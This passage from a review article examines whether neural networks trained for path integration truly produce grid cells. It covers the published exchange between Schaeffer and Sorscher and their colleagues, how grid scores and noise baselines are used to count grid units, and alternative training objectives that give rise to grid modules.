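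This is strong evidence that accurate position tracking does not require grids. It is less clear which part of the change removed them. In an online summary, the team describes the change as a small amount of variety, but the widest fields could be about 17 times as wide as the narrowest. Dorrell and Whittington argue that the theory itself explains the loss, because more realistic place cells do not single out one spatial frequency. If they are right, the mixed widths are a more likely cause than the extra fields. Targets of different widths have rings of different radii, so averaging over them spreads the power across many frequencies. Extra fields of the same width at random positions would, on average, leave the shape of the spectrum unchanged. Varying the widths and the number of fields separately, starting with small changes, could test this.

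Other groups have also found that a network can be accurate without forming clear grids. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reported grid-like units in a network that navigated by vision and had no memory of past events. When the simulated place cells were active only in one part of the environment, no clear grid structure formed, although the network still reached a very low error. This result shows that grids depend on how the place-cell targets cover the space, so they are less widespread than the title suggests.

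*Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) followed up directly on the critique. Its networks normally developed hexagonal units, but with Gaussian place cells as targets, they lost the hexagonal pattern while still tracking position as well as before. Another version could not path-integrate at all but still formed grid-like units. This second result shows that path integration is not necessary for grid cells, at least in this kind of model, although the paper concludes from it that path integration is not sufficient. The Gaussian result does show that path integration is not sufficient. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* supports the same conclusion, because it path-integrates without grid cells.

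### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. They described the critique as claiming that grid cells are more fragile than earlier papers had reported, and argued that its results were entirely consistent with their theory's predictions of when hexagonal grids appear.

Much of this is fair. The theory appeared in 2019, three years before the critique, and it never predicted hexagonal grids for arbitrary targets. In their 2023 article, Sorscher and colleagues write that a network "will have a tendency to develop hexagonal grid maps" if it has to generate relatively narrow centre-surround place-cell maps, with little total activity and no negative firing rates. Failures with Cartesian, polar or equal-height DoG targets do not contradict that claim, though they do count against the path integration hypothesis, which does not specify a target. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves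 used the theory's Fourier analysis to explain why most targets fail.

The DoG sweep is harder to answer this way, because most networks inside the predicted range still failed. The theory is better at predicting which targets will fail than at guaranteeing that a suitable target will succeed.

The reply also defended two specific results. Schaeffer and colleagues had reported that grids could disappear after a modest change in the width of the DoS target. Sorscher and colleagues answered that the results were robust to width, and showed this for widths from 11 to 13 cm in networks with 4,096 hidden units, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had used 1,024. Sorscher and colleagues also maintained that Gaussian targets could produce lattices with suitable settings, and released code that did so. The lattices were square, and the code used a more complex network similar to DeepMind's, with an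 LSTM layer followed by a dense layer. The grid units were in the dense layer, which had 50% dropout.

Another argument for the trained networks is that some can track position outside the training arena. Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk through the gap. In DeepMind's network, the hidden units' activity usually froze at its value at the boundary. Sorscher and colleagues' own networks kept tracking position if they were trained with a moderate penalty on large weights. The 10 cm criterion in the critics' sweep does not test this ability, so some gridless networks that counted as successes might lose track of position outside the arena. However, Sorscher and colleagues attribute the better tracking to the weight penalty and the more hexagonal maps to the ban on negative activity. Their experiment therefore does not show that a network needs hexagonal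 maps to track position beyond the walls.

### The 2023 rejoinder

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the widths tested in the reply covered a much narrower range than their own sweep of 8 to 20 cm. The reply had noted only one difference in published settings, the number of hidden units, so they repeated their sweep with 4,096 units. Grid units again depended strongly on the target's width, and all the networks still tracked position well.

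The rerun makes network size an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. But the two groups also seem to disagree about results within the narrow range. In their online summary, Schaeffer and colleagues had said that a width of 12 cm works well and that 11 and 13 cm do not, while the reply presented 11 to 13 cm as evidence of robustness. This may be partly because the two groups use different criteria for deciding that a network has grid units. A network whose share of grid units falls from high to moderate could count as either robust or fragile.

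In the theory, the lattice spacing would be about 7.5 times the width of the bump, or 0.6 m for a width of 8 cm and 1.5 m for 20 cm. Both spacings fit into a 2.2 m arena, so the theory predicts lattices throughout this range from the spectrum alone. Sorscher and colleagues expect the walls to favour square lattices when the target is broad. This could explain why hexagons disappear at large widths, but not why a width of 11 cm would work less well than 12 cm.

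For Gaussian targets, Schaeffer and colleagues took the released code and changed one setting at a time. Three kinds of change removed the square lattices:

- **Dropout.** The lattices disappeared when the team reduced dropout from 50% to 30%, and also when they almost eliminated it. Position tracking did not suffer.
- **Optimiser.** They disappeared when the team replaced the Adam optimiser with SGD, again without harming position tracking.
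- **Learning rate.** They disappeared at a lower learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step.

The evidence on the learning rate is weaker than the rest. The main text states that lowering it left position tracking intact, but a caption in the appendix reports that a high learning rate improved performance. If so, the networks trained at a low rate may have lacked lattices partly because they had learned the task less well. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* provides independent evidence that the learning rate matters. Square grid units began to emerge when the rate was relatively high, and became pervasive when the rate was higher still and training no longer capped the size of the gradients.

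The dropout result also applies to DeepMind's original model, whose architecture the new code resembled. Banino and colleagues had reported that their grid-like units required regularisation such as dropout, and in 2022 Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that DeepMind's Gaussian targets gave neither square nor hexagonal grids without it. Neurons are noisy, and a code that still works when half the units are silent has to be redundant. A modeller could therefore defend dropout as a crude model of the need to tolerate noise, which Cueva and Wei's networks also had to do to preserve a position. The lattices would then be evidence about noise tolerance combined with position coding, and the modeller would need to explain why 50% dropout is realistic and 30% is not.

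The location of the lattices also weakens their connection to path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues found no lattices in the released model's recurrent units, which carry information from one time step to the next. The lattices were only in the dense layer that receives input from those units, and the dense layer's units have no connections to one another.

Finally, the team trained plain recurrent networks on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm, using both ReLU and tanh. Neither version developed lattices beyond what smoothed noise would produce. The team also cited work by Dehong Xu and colleagues, whose networks formed lattices from Gaussian targets only with an additional loss term. These results suggest that networks trained on a Gaussian target can form lattices, but only with some other constraint.

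### Predicting recordings from real neurons

Supporters of the trained networks also have evidence that does not depend on counting grid units. Sorscher and colleagues predicted the rate maps of 778 neurons recorded in rats by fitting a weighted sum of their network's rate maps to each neuron's map. These predictions were nearly as accurate as those based on recordings from another animal, and much more accurate than those based on a set of perfect hexagonal maps. Aran Nayebi and colleagues had reported a similar match with mouse recordings in 2021.

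Schaeffer and colleagues called this a puzzle, since the networks had few grid units, a single module and unrealistic targets. They suggested that the networks might predict well because their rate maps were more varied. A common measure of variety is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one of its principal components. The ratio is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1 if a single component has all the variance. When a set of maps has a higher ratio, the regression has more distinct patterns to combine and so a better chance of fitting any recording.

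Schaeffer and colleagues trained the five architectures from the mouse study with five seeds each and found that architectures with higher participation ratios also had higher published prediction scores. They cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence. By the time of the rejoinder, two other groups had found a similar relationship in studies of vision and hearing.

As a control, Sorscher and colleagues generated random maps that matched the recorded neurons only in their average activity and in the correlations between values. These maps predicted the recordings about as well as the trained network did. Sorscher and colleagues inferred that the brain's irregular spatial cells have little structure beyond those statistics. In the dispute about grid cells, a high prediction score therefore cannot show that the brain and the network learned their maps for the same reason, because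 maps with no training objective can score about as well.

### What remains in dispute

Both groups accept that a network can path-integrate without hexagonal grids, and that the same targets can produce grids in a network that does not path-integrate. They also agree that the target's spatial frequencies strongly affect the result. Schaeffer and colleagues say the reply confirmed their central findings. The two groups still disagree about how fragile the grids are, how openly earlier papers presented the choices behind them, whether those choices are biologically plausible, and what the papers claimed.

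The critics have the broader evidence on fragility, including the wider range of widths and the two failed sibling runs. But Dorrell and Whittington argue that fine-tuning is "clearly not fatal since the brain could simply use these parameters". Evolution or development might well settle on a narrow range of settings. The trained network could therefore still be a model of the brain, but it doesn't follow that the task alone produces grids. If grids appear only at certain settings, those settings are part of the explanation, and one needs separate evidence that the brain has them.

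The rejoinder says the critique was never about fine-tuning. It says the main objection is that researchers selected an improbable target to obtain grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration. This is the stronger objection, but the reply's reading of the critique as a claim about fine-tuning was understandable, because the 2022 paper lists sensitivity to hyperparameters and seeds among its main results.

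The charge of hidden choices is stronger against some papers than others, and strongest where the Stanford group's earlier text described a DoG but their code used a DoS, a difference readers could not have discovered from the papers. It hardly applies to Cueva and Wei, who were open about their constraints. Hidden choices are not evidence of bad faith, because researchers who know what grid cells look like can adjust targets and penalties until grid cells appear, and sincerely regard each adjustment as a step towards realism.

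Biological plausibility is the most serious problem for the defence. Dorrell and Whittington think the choice of a DoG-like target threatens the theory more than fine-tuning does, because a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the DoS target does not improve position tracking, so a modeller cannot justify it by performance either. In a companion paper on the theory's assumptions, they conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. That goes somewhat further than their evidence, which undermines only one proposed origin. A different constraint in the brain could still favour a single spatial frequency in a similar way.

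Schaeffer and colleagues also make a general argument that would apply even if the target were realistic. Different objectives can have the same solution, so we cannot infer which objective the brain optimises from a network that reproduces the brain's responses. A single objective can also have many solutions, and the network and the brain may arrive at different ones. They expect agreement mainly in what a whole population of neurons represents. For example, any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs needs some representation of round red objects, but it can spread that representation over individual neurons in many ways. Claims about grid cells concern the responses of individual neurons, which the task constrains much less.

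The disagreement over wording matters in practice because later papers repeat the short version of a result. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing*, which proposes a different explanation of grid cells based on sequences of neural activity, says that grid-like firing emerges in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints", the phrase from the abstract in *Neuron*. The passage takes the networks to show that path integration is an important driving force behind grid cells. It then warns that such results often depend on specific hyperparameter choices, but does not mention the readout target.

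## How grid units are counted

Whether a network "has grid units" depends on how each unit is scored, what score counts as a grid unit, and how the unit scores are combined to classify the network. Path integration does not determine any of these criteria, so they are also modeller's choices, although they are applied only after training. Two groups that count differently can therefore reach different conclusions about similar networks.

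### The grid score

According to *A Survey of Entorhinal Grid Cell Properties* (2018), Sargolini and colleagues introduced the score, also called gridness, for recorded neurons. Sorscher and colleagues compute it for network units in four steps:

1. Start with the unit's rate map.
2. Compute the spatial autocorrelogram. Shift a copy of the map by some distance in some direction and correlate the parts that overlap. Doing this for every possible shift gives a new map, with a peak at its centre, where the shift is zero. A hexagonal lattice produces six more peaks around the centre, because it lines up with itself after a shift of one lattice spacing in any of six directions.
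3. Cut a circular region out of the autocorrelogram, rotate it in steps of 30°, and correlate each rotated version with the original. A hexagonal lattice should match well at 60° and 120° and badly at 30°, 90° and 150°.
4. Take the lowest correlation at the angles that should match, and subtract the highest correlation at the angles that should not.

If c(θ) is the correlation after a rotation by θ, then

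grid score = min[c(60°), c(120°)] − max[c(30°), c(90°), c(150°)]

For example, if c is 0.8 at 60° and 120°, −0.2 at 30° and 150°, and −0.1 at 90°, the score is 0.8 − (−0.1) = 0.9. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so no score can exceed 2. A perfect square lattice matches itself after a quarter turn, so c(90°) is 1 and the score is zero or less.

### High scores without a lattice

The score measures symmetry around the centre of the autocorrelogram, and a map can have this symmetry without repeating. For example, a unit might be active in only three places, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A shifted copy of its map overlaps the original when the shift moves one active place onto another. Six shifts do this, one in each direction along each side of the triangle. They are equal in length and point 60° apart, so the autocorrelogram has six evenly spaced peaks around its centre, as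 a grid cell's does. In the ideal case, c(60°) is 1 and the correlations at 30° and 90° are near or below zero, which gives a score of about 1 or more.

The same holds for any map with threefold symmetry. An autocorrelogram always looks the same after a half turn, so if it is also unchanged by a third of a turn, it is unchanged by a sixth of a turn. This explains the high-scoring triangular maps in the Gaussian networks of Schaeffer and colleagues. They treat the number of high-scoring units as an upper bound on the number of grid units.

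It is also hard to see whether a map repeats in the standard 2.2 m arena. Sorscher and colleagues built artificial grid maps to match the scale of their trained network, using waves with about 2.5 crests across the arena. That puts the lattice points about 1 m apart, so only five or six fit. They also report that their networks' hexagonal pattern continued when they expanded the arena beyond the walls used in training, which is stronger evidence of a lattice than a high score inside those walls.

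The score also doesn't depend on the sign of the pattern. Reversing a map's sign leaves its autocorrelogram unchanged, so a unit that is active everywhere except at the points of a hexagonal lattice scores as high as a grid unit.

Some researchers who record from animals add a second criterion. *Grid cells show field-to-field variability* (2017) selected neurons using a combined cutoff for grid score and sparsity, a measure of how concentrated a cell's activity is. The cells it discarded tended to have noisy maps in which a lattice was hard to see. If modellers use the grid score alone, their share of grid units isn't directly comparable with a share of neurons selected this way.

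### Thresholds and verdicts on networks

In Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep, a network passed if just one unit met the threshold of 0.8. This rule is so lenient that failing it is good evidence against the path integration hypothesis, but passing it is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

The rule also becomes more lenient as networks grow. Suppose that one map in 1,000 scores above 0.8 by chance, and that units are independent. A network with 1,024 hidden units has a 64% chance of passing without any real grid units, and one with 4,096 has a 98% chance. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a pass-or-fail result based on one unit cannot be compared across networks of different sizes.

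Showing only the best units creates a similar bias. Sorscher and colleagues display the 25 most grid-like units from their own network and from DeepMind's. Those 25 are the top 0.6% of the 4,096 units in their network, but the top 4.9% of the 512 in DeepMind's layer. The larger network's selection would therefore look more grid-like even if both networks had the same distribution of scores. Elsewhere, they avoid this problem by also comparing the full distributions.

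The share of units above a threshold can depend heavily on where the threshold is set. In a 2026 network trained without place-cell targets, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the count from 58 units to 542. The share does not automatically grow with network size.

Other studies report an average. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) uses the mean grid score to compare leaky networks, whose units retain part of their previous activity from one step to the next. It finds that the mean is highest when the leak parameter is between 0.90 and 0.95, whatever the noise strength. A mean is useful for comparing settings, but it is a poor guide to how many grid units there are. A network has a mean of 0.12 if a tenth of its units score 1.2 and the rest score zero, but also if every unit scores 0.12, in which case it probably has no grid units.

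Plotting the share of units that score above each possible threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for each readout target, is more informative than reporting the share above a single threshold. Readers can then apply any threshold and see whether one network has a larger share than another at every threshold or only at some.

### Comparison with random noise

Even a full distribution of scores is hard to interpret without knowing how maps with no lattice would score. Smooth random maps provide this null distribution. Like the maps of trained units, they contain broad bumps, some of which form rough triangles or hexagons by chance.

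Sorscher and colleagues made their null maps by low-pass filtering, which keeps the slow variations in a random pattern and removes the fast ones. They drew random strengths for all waves up to a maximum frequency, added the waves, and cut out maps of 40 by 40 pixels. The maximum was 0.0625 cycles per pixel, so the shortest waves had 2.5 crests across the map. The artificial grid maps that they matched to their trained network also had 2.5 crests across, so the bumps in the noise were about as fine as the fields of a grid unit.

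The scores of DeepMind's units were indistinguishable from those of this noise. The threshold Banino and colleagues used to count about a quarter of those units as grid-like would therefore also admit roughly a quarter of the noise maps. Even if the count is correct, it is not evidence of hexagonal lattices.

Sorscher and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2019 paper. When they trained networks on very narrow place-cell targets like DeepMind's, the hidden units developed irregular maps that only occasionally looked hexagonal. In their theory, such maps are arbitrary mixtures of waves, like filtered noise, and some mixtures happen to be nearly hexagonal. The units could still be useful for navigation, since DeepMind's network did track its position. The noise comparison tests only whether the maps are more hexagonal than chance would make them.

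The count also depends on the choice of null. A ReLU unit cannot have negative activity, so its map often consists of separate patches of activity with zeros between them, which unprocessed noise does not resemble. In their 2023 rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore filtered random noise and then set its negative values to zero. Sorscher and colleagues did not do this. Their null suits the linear units in DeepMind's network but is less suitable for their own ReLU networks.

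Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the width of the filter. Networks trained on Gaussian targets scored below the noise at almost every width. As a positive control, the team used networks trained on the DoS target at its best width, which are known to develop grids. These scored above the noise at most but not all filter widths, particularly among the highest-scoring units. A researcher who tried only one width could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even about a network with real grid units. Showing several widths, or matching the smoothness of the noise to that of the network's own maps, is safer.

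### Predicting recordings instead of counting

Counting grid units leaves out most of the neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex. Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues note in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (2021) that the majority do not have the stereotyped responses of grid, border or head-direction cells. They compared networks with mice by linear regression, which Sorscher and colleagues applied to rat recordings and which requires no grid score or threshold. They scored each network by the correlation between the predicted and actual maps, which they call neural predictivity. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, networks trained on a DoS target explained nearly 100% of the variance that other mice explained.

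This test and the grid score can give opposite results. DeepMind's network predicted the activity of the recorded rat neurons about as well as Sorscher and colleagues' own network did, although the units in DeepMind's network were no more grid-like than noise. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a network has grid units.

Schaeffer and colleagues object to the method because activity with more dimensions may predict better for that reason alone. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², measures the effective number of dimensions, where each λ is the variance of one component. Three components with variances 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2, the same as two equally strong components.

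The measure helps explain why perfect grid maps predict recordings poorly. A hexagonal map made from three waves is a weighted sum of three cosines and three sines, and shifting the map changes only the weights. A complete module of such maps therefore has a participation ratio of 6, whether it contains 20 units or 2,000. A regression on one module can combine only six patterns, plus a constant if the method includes one. In the trained network, Sorscher and colleagues found that the six directions corresponding to a perfect grid account for 52% of the variance in activity, so almost half comes from other patterns.

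### How strong is the dimensionality objection?

Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence from grid-cell networks is limited. They could not rerun the mouse study's regression because its analysis code was not public, and the five architectures they compared differ in more than dimensionality.

The studies of vision and hearing make the pattern more credible. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Elmoznino and Bonner, who predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques from image-recognition networks, and Tuckute and colleagues, who predicted human brain scans from networks that process sound. In both cases, accuracy on held-out data rose roughly with the logarithm of the participation ratio, so it increased about as much between 10 and 20 dimensions as between 20 and 40. These are correlations, so the number of dimensions may not be the cause of the better predictions. Better-trained networks might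 have both more varied activity and more brain-like features.

Other work cited in the rejoinder tests the regression method itself. Han, Poggio and Cheung included the correct network among the candidates and found that regression identified it poorly. Canatar and colleagues showed mathematically that a network can predict a target's activity well if its own activity has suitable spectral properties relative to the target's, even if the two work in entirely different ways.

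That result also suggests that the objection is too strong if it means that high-dimensional activity predicts well regardless of its content. A set of very fine-grained random maps has many dimensions but should predict smooth maps poorly. The random maps that did well in Sorscher and colleagues' control had the right spatial scales because they shared the recorded neurons' correlations.

The trained networks' accuracy counts somewhat in their favour, because it was similar to that of the control maps, which took their spatial scales from the recordings, while the networks were not fitted to the neurons beforehand. But the modeller sets the width of the target, which strongly affects the spatial scale of a network's maps, so even this match may partly result from the modeller's choices.

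### What a sound count reports

A sound count starts by comparing the full distribution of grid scores with the distribution for noise that has similar smoothness and the same restriction on negative values. If the threshold is the score that 5% of noise maps exceed, about 26 units in a layer of 512 will pass by chance, and about 205 in a layer of 4,096. Only a count well above these numbers is evidence of grid units. Researchers should also report the count at several thresholds and show maps from just above each one, since readers can learn little about borderline cases from a network's best maps.

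The units of one network are trained together, so they are not independent samples, and a network with 400 grid units is still only one successful training run. A study claiming that a task produces grid units should therefore report the share of networks that pass, not only results for single units. It should give this share separately for each setting, with the number of seeds. The denominator should include every network that learned the task, whether or not it developed a lattice.

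## Objectives that produce grids without place-cell targets

The networks discussed so far learned to reproduce an encoding of position that a researcher had chosen. One possible reply to the critics is that the researchers left out part of the problem. Path integration requires only that the code for the next position can be computed from the current code and the movement, and many codes without grids meet that requirement. An animal also has to tell places apart with a limited number of neurons that cannot fire at negative rates. Several groups have added requirements like these to the training objective, removed the place-cell target and obtained grids.

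### Preserving distances

Conformal isometry is the requirement that small movements in space change the code by a proportional distance in every direction:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖ for small Δx

Here g(x) lists the activity of all units at position x, and s is a fixed scale. Markus Pettersen and colleagues turned this into a loss, which Dorrell and Whittington analyse in their review. Its main term is an average over pairs of positions:

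exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σx²) · (‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²

The first factor is close to 1 for nearby positions and close to 0 for distant ones, so only distances up to about σx matter. The second is the mismatch between distance in the room and distance in the code. Pettersen and colleagues also required non-negative activity and a code of fixed length, and added a term that depends on the units' summed activity and limits the code's capacity. This produced hexagonal maps without path integration.

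Dorrell and Whittington show that this loss selects a spatial frequency, much as a difference-of-Gaussians target does. Waves much longer than σx barely change within the region that counts, so they do little to reduce the loss. Very short waves make nearby positions look too different. The best frequency lies in between and scales with 1/σx. The modeller therefore still sets the grid spacing, through σx instead of the width of a place cell. If σx is much larger than the room, the best code consists of place cells. The code also depends on the capacity term, for unexplained reasons. It is hexagonal when that term measures activity by its sum, but not when it uses squares.

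A short calculation suggests that conformal isometry only weakly favours hexagonal lattices over square ones, although it is often said to favour hexagons because they are the most symmetric lattice. Suppose that a module's units cover every shift of a lattice made from waves of equal wavelength. For very small steps, a square lattice (two perpendicular waves) and a hexagonal lattice (three waves at 60°) both change the code by the same amount in every direction, so the lattices differ only for longer steps. With a step of 1/(2π) of the wavelength, or about 16%, the change in the code varies with direction by about 2% for the square lattice and about 0.02% for the hexagonal one. Conformal isometry therefore rules out stripes easily, but it distinguishes squares from hexagons only if training is sensitive to small errors or includes longer steps.

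Adding path integration to the distance-preserving loss aligns the hexagonal maps into a single module. Dehong Xu and colleagues also obtained one module in a standard recurrent network, using a conformal constraint, non-negative activity and a code of fixed length.

### One matrix for each movement

The most complete mathematical argument comes from Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, who start from the movement rule described earlier:

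g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x

The simpler case of an angle shows why this leads to waves. Two neurons can represent an angle θ by the values cos(nθ) and sin(nθ), where n is a whole number. Turning by Δθ rotates this pair of values by nΔθ, whatever the starting angle, so the same matrix works for every θ. Each wave takes up two neurons, so N neurons can hold fewer than N/2 waves. For positions on a floor, the waves are stripes, each with a direction and spacing, and every neuron's map is a weighted sum of the same limited set of stripes.

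This rule alone allows meaningless mixtures of waves. Dorrell and colleagues add non-negative activity, a limit on each neuron's average squared activity, and a loss that penalises similar codes for different places:

L = average of χ(x, x′) · exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σg²)

The average is taken over pairs of positions, weighted by how often the animal visits them. The factor χ is near 0 for positions closer than a chosen length l and near 1 for distant ones. The exponential is near 1 when two codes are similar and near 0 when the distance between them is much larger than σg.

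Non-negativity explains why the maps repeat. A wave dips below zero, so a neuron has to add a constant to it, and the constant uses up activity without distinguishing places. Adding harmonics, which are waves at multiples of the original frequency, raises the lowest points. A single cosine needs a constant 1.41 times its root-mean-square size. Adding a second harmonic at half the amplitude lowers that factor to 0.95. A full set of harmonics gives a lattice of peaks. Because the population has few waves to share, the other neurons can best meet the same constraint by using the same waves with different shifts, so together they form a module.

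The choice of hexagons depends on which waves are useful. Waves shorter than l mainly separate positions too close to matter, and waves much longer than the visited area hardly vary within it. The preferred frequencies therefore lie in a band, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into that band. Simulations with few neurons produced one hexagonal module.

Several modules appear when σg is small enough for the remaining confusions between places to matter. Waves within a lattice have simple frequency ratios, which make places harder to tell apart because the combined pattern repeats sooner. Along a line, waves of 40 and 60 cm repeat together every 1.2 m, while waves of 40 and 57 cm repeat together only every 22.8 m. But simple ratios also make it easier to keep each neuron's activity above zero. With separate modules, the ratios can be simple within each module and less simple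 between modules.

Dorrell and colleagues removed the requirements one at a time in simulations of a small space that wraps around at its edges. Without non-negativity, the maps were irregular waves. Without the loss that separates places, they were random mixtures added to a large constant. Without the movement rule, they had bumps like those of grid cells, but in scattered positions. These results support the claim that each requirement is necessary for grids in this model.

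However, Dorrell and colleagues say that their argument for hexagons is partly heuristic. Their simulations also adjusted the frequencies and strengths of the waves directly, so they show which code scores well on the objective but not whether a recurrent network would learn it. Non-negativity may not be necessary either, since earlier models by Ruiqi Gao and colleagues formed grids without it. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that Gao's extra requirement of equal changes in every direction might explain this, but say they are unsure.

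### A recurrent network with several modules

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, did train a recurrent network. The group had criticised hand-made targets the year before, and here they proposed an alternative. In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from relations within the data instead of from labelled answers. Their network has 128 units and no position output. At each step, a small network converts the velocity into a full matrix of recurrent weights:

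g(t) = Norm(ReLU(W(v(t)) g(t − 1)))

Norm rescales the activities so that the code always has length one. For each training batch, the researchers drew 60 random velocities and shuffled them into 130 different orders. All the resulting paths start at the same point and end at the same point, and they often cross. Four losses then shape the code:

| Loss | What training minimises | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
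| Separation | Σ exp(−‖g − g′‖²/2σg²), over pairs more than σx apart | different places get different codes |
| Path invariance | Σ ‖g − g′‖², over pairs less than σx apart | the same place gets the same code by any route |
| Capacity | −‖average of g‖² | all codes move closer together |
| Conformal isometry | variance of ‖g(t) − g(t − 1)‖ / ‖v(t)‖, over steps shorter than σx | equal short steps change the code equally |

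The capacity loss seems to work against separation. It is meant to fit the places seen in training into as little of the space of possible codes as it can, leaving codes for places the network has not visited.

Most units became periodic, and they formed three modules. The grid periods stayed the same in simulated boxes of 2, 3 and 4 m, although the training paths stayed within 1.2 m of the start. This improves on the networks trained on place-cell targets, which usually had one module and often failed outside the training arena. The training paths also had no walls, so walls can't have caused the lattices, as they might have in earlier work.

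The ablations are less reassuring about the hexagonal shape. When Schaeffer and colleagues removed the conformal isometry loss, several modules still formed, but their lattices were sheared and closer to square. The data may have caused this, because they drew each velocity component uniformly between −0.15 and 0.15 m, so the possible steps fill a square and the longest ones point toward its corners. Drawing directions uniformly would show whether the square lattices came from this sampling. Whatever the cause, the separation loss, the movement rule and non-negative activity were not enough to produce hexagons in this network.

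Removing the capacity loss left a single module, and reducing σg produced place-like units. The other ablations removed all spatial tuning. The team also varied the main settings by roughly a factor of three and found several modules throughout, but limited computing power prevented a wider search. The same group had tested earlier models in a sweep of more than 11,000 networks, so the evidence of robustness here is much narrower.

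The objective also uses more information about position than its name might suggest. The separation and invariance losses depend on the distance between points on different paths, which the training code computes by adding up the velocities (path integration). The network never has to output a position, so no one has built a spatial frequency into its output. But an animal learning this way would need some other signal, perhaps from landmarks, to recognise when it had returned to the same place.

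### Linear and nonlinear objectives

Dorrell and Whittington propose that two choices explain much of the variation between these models: whether the code must support path integration, and how the objective rewards telling positions apart.

An objective that is linear in similarity keeps rewarding greater separation between codes that are already easy to distinguish. If it rewards squared distance, measured in units of σg, moving two codes from a distance of 0 to 1 earns 1 point, and moving another pair from 3 to 4 earns 7. Under the exponential loss, the first change lowers the penalty by 0.39 and the second by only 0.01, so most of the gain comes from separating places whose codes are still similar. This favours codes that use combinations of active cells, in which each cell can help represent many places. Reading out such a code requires a nonlinear decoder, because each place corresponds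 to a conjunction of cells that are also active elsewhere.

Dorrell and Whittington optimised non-negative codes of fixed length under all four combinations. With few neurons, they found:

| Objective for telling positions apart | Without path integration | With path integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | place cells | one grid module |
| Nonlinear | cells with several scattered fields | several grid modules |

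In each row, path integration adds the aligned, shifted copies that let the same update work at every position. These copies are inefficient for encoding position alone, so Dorrell and Whittington regard them as a sign of path integration. They describe grid cells as the most efficient path-integrating code, a narrower claim than calling them the most efficient code for space.

The table applies only when neurons are scarce. If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases, because each position can have its own cell. The number of positions depends on the resolution the animal needs. At a resolution of 5 cm, the standard 2.2 m arena contains 1,936 squares, fewer than the 4,096 hidden units that Sorscher and colleagues used. At 2 cm, it contains 12,100. On this account, many laboratory simulations may not have the shortage of neurons that makes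 grids worthwhile, and a place-cell target can hide this by requiring a particular spatial frequency anyway. Rats have tens of thousands of grid cells, by the review's estimate. Even 10,000 cells could cover 25 m² at 5 cm resolution with one cell per square, so the argument for grids in rats depends on larger territories, finer resolution or the need for many cells per place.

Dorrell and colleagues had reported that more neurons lead to more grid modules, which seems to conflict with place cells being the best code when neurons are plentiful. Both results could hold if, as neurons are added or σg shrinks, the best code changes from one grid module to several, and then to place cells once each position can have its own cell. In Schaeffer and colleagues' ablation, a smaller σg gave place-like units, which fits the last step. A single sweep from very few neurons to more neurons than positions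 would test this.

The evidence for the lower right cell of the table is also less independent than it looks. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution without being built in, and one comes from a paper they co-wrote, *Actionable Neural Representations*. The other is the network of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose separation loss uses the same exponential, with a sharp cutoff in place of χ. Several other models have modules because their designers divided the movement matrices into separate blocks. The two models show that one nonlinear loss works both in a direct optimisation and in a trained recurrent network, but not yet that other nonlinear losses would work. The nonlinear loss is also not sufficient in a recurrent network, because only one module remained when Schaeffer and colleagues kept it but removed the capacity loss.

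### Predicting the next sensation

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* describes a network trained to reduce the squared error of its prediction of the next sensory input. The loss contains no positions or distances. The simulated senses consist of 1,024 channels, each varying smoothly and at random across a 2.2 m arena. At every step, the network receives the current values, some of them masked, along with its speed and how far it has turned.

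Half of the 2,048 units receive this input, and the other half receive only signals from within the network. The recurrent weights obey Dale's law, so each unit either excites all the units it connects to or inhibits all of them. The team made 80% of the units excitatory and 20% inhibitory. They also added noise that grows with a unit's activity, and they fixed the bias terms at zero, so no constant shifts a unit's activity up or down.

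In the main run, 58 units passed a grid-score threshold of 0.3, and 307 counted as place-like. Most of the grid-like units were in the half without direct input. The periodicity is worth taking seriously for two reasons. The grid-like units had an average spacing of 25.6 cm, so an ideal lattice with that spacing would have about 85 points in the arena, compared with five or six in the standard networks. The team also required at least four separate fields, which excludes the isolated triangles that can inflate a grid score.

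The channels' correlations also fall off smoothly with distance, as they do for plain Gaussian place cells, so their combined spectrum should peak at zero and have no ring. Under the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, the output alone should not produce a lattice. This network is therefore a more independent route to grids than a model that preserves distances.

The counts vary widely with the seed and the threshold. The main run's 58 is nearly twice the ten-seed average of 30.0, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises it to 542. The team argues that the strict threshold misses lattices that are distorted near the walls. This is plausible, but a lower threshold also lets in more patterns that are symmetric by chance. The team did not compare either count with the count for smoothed noise.

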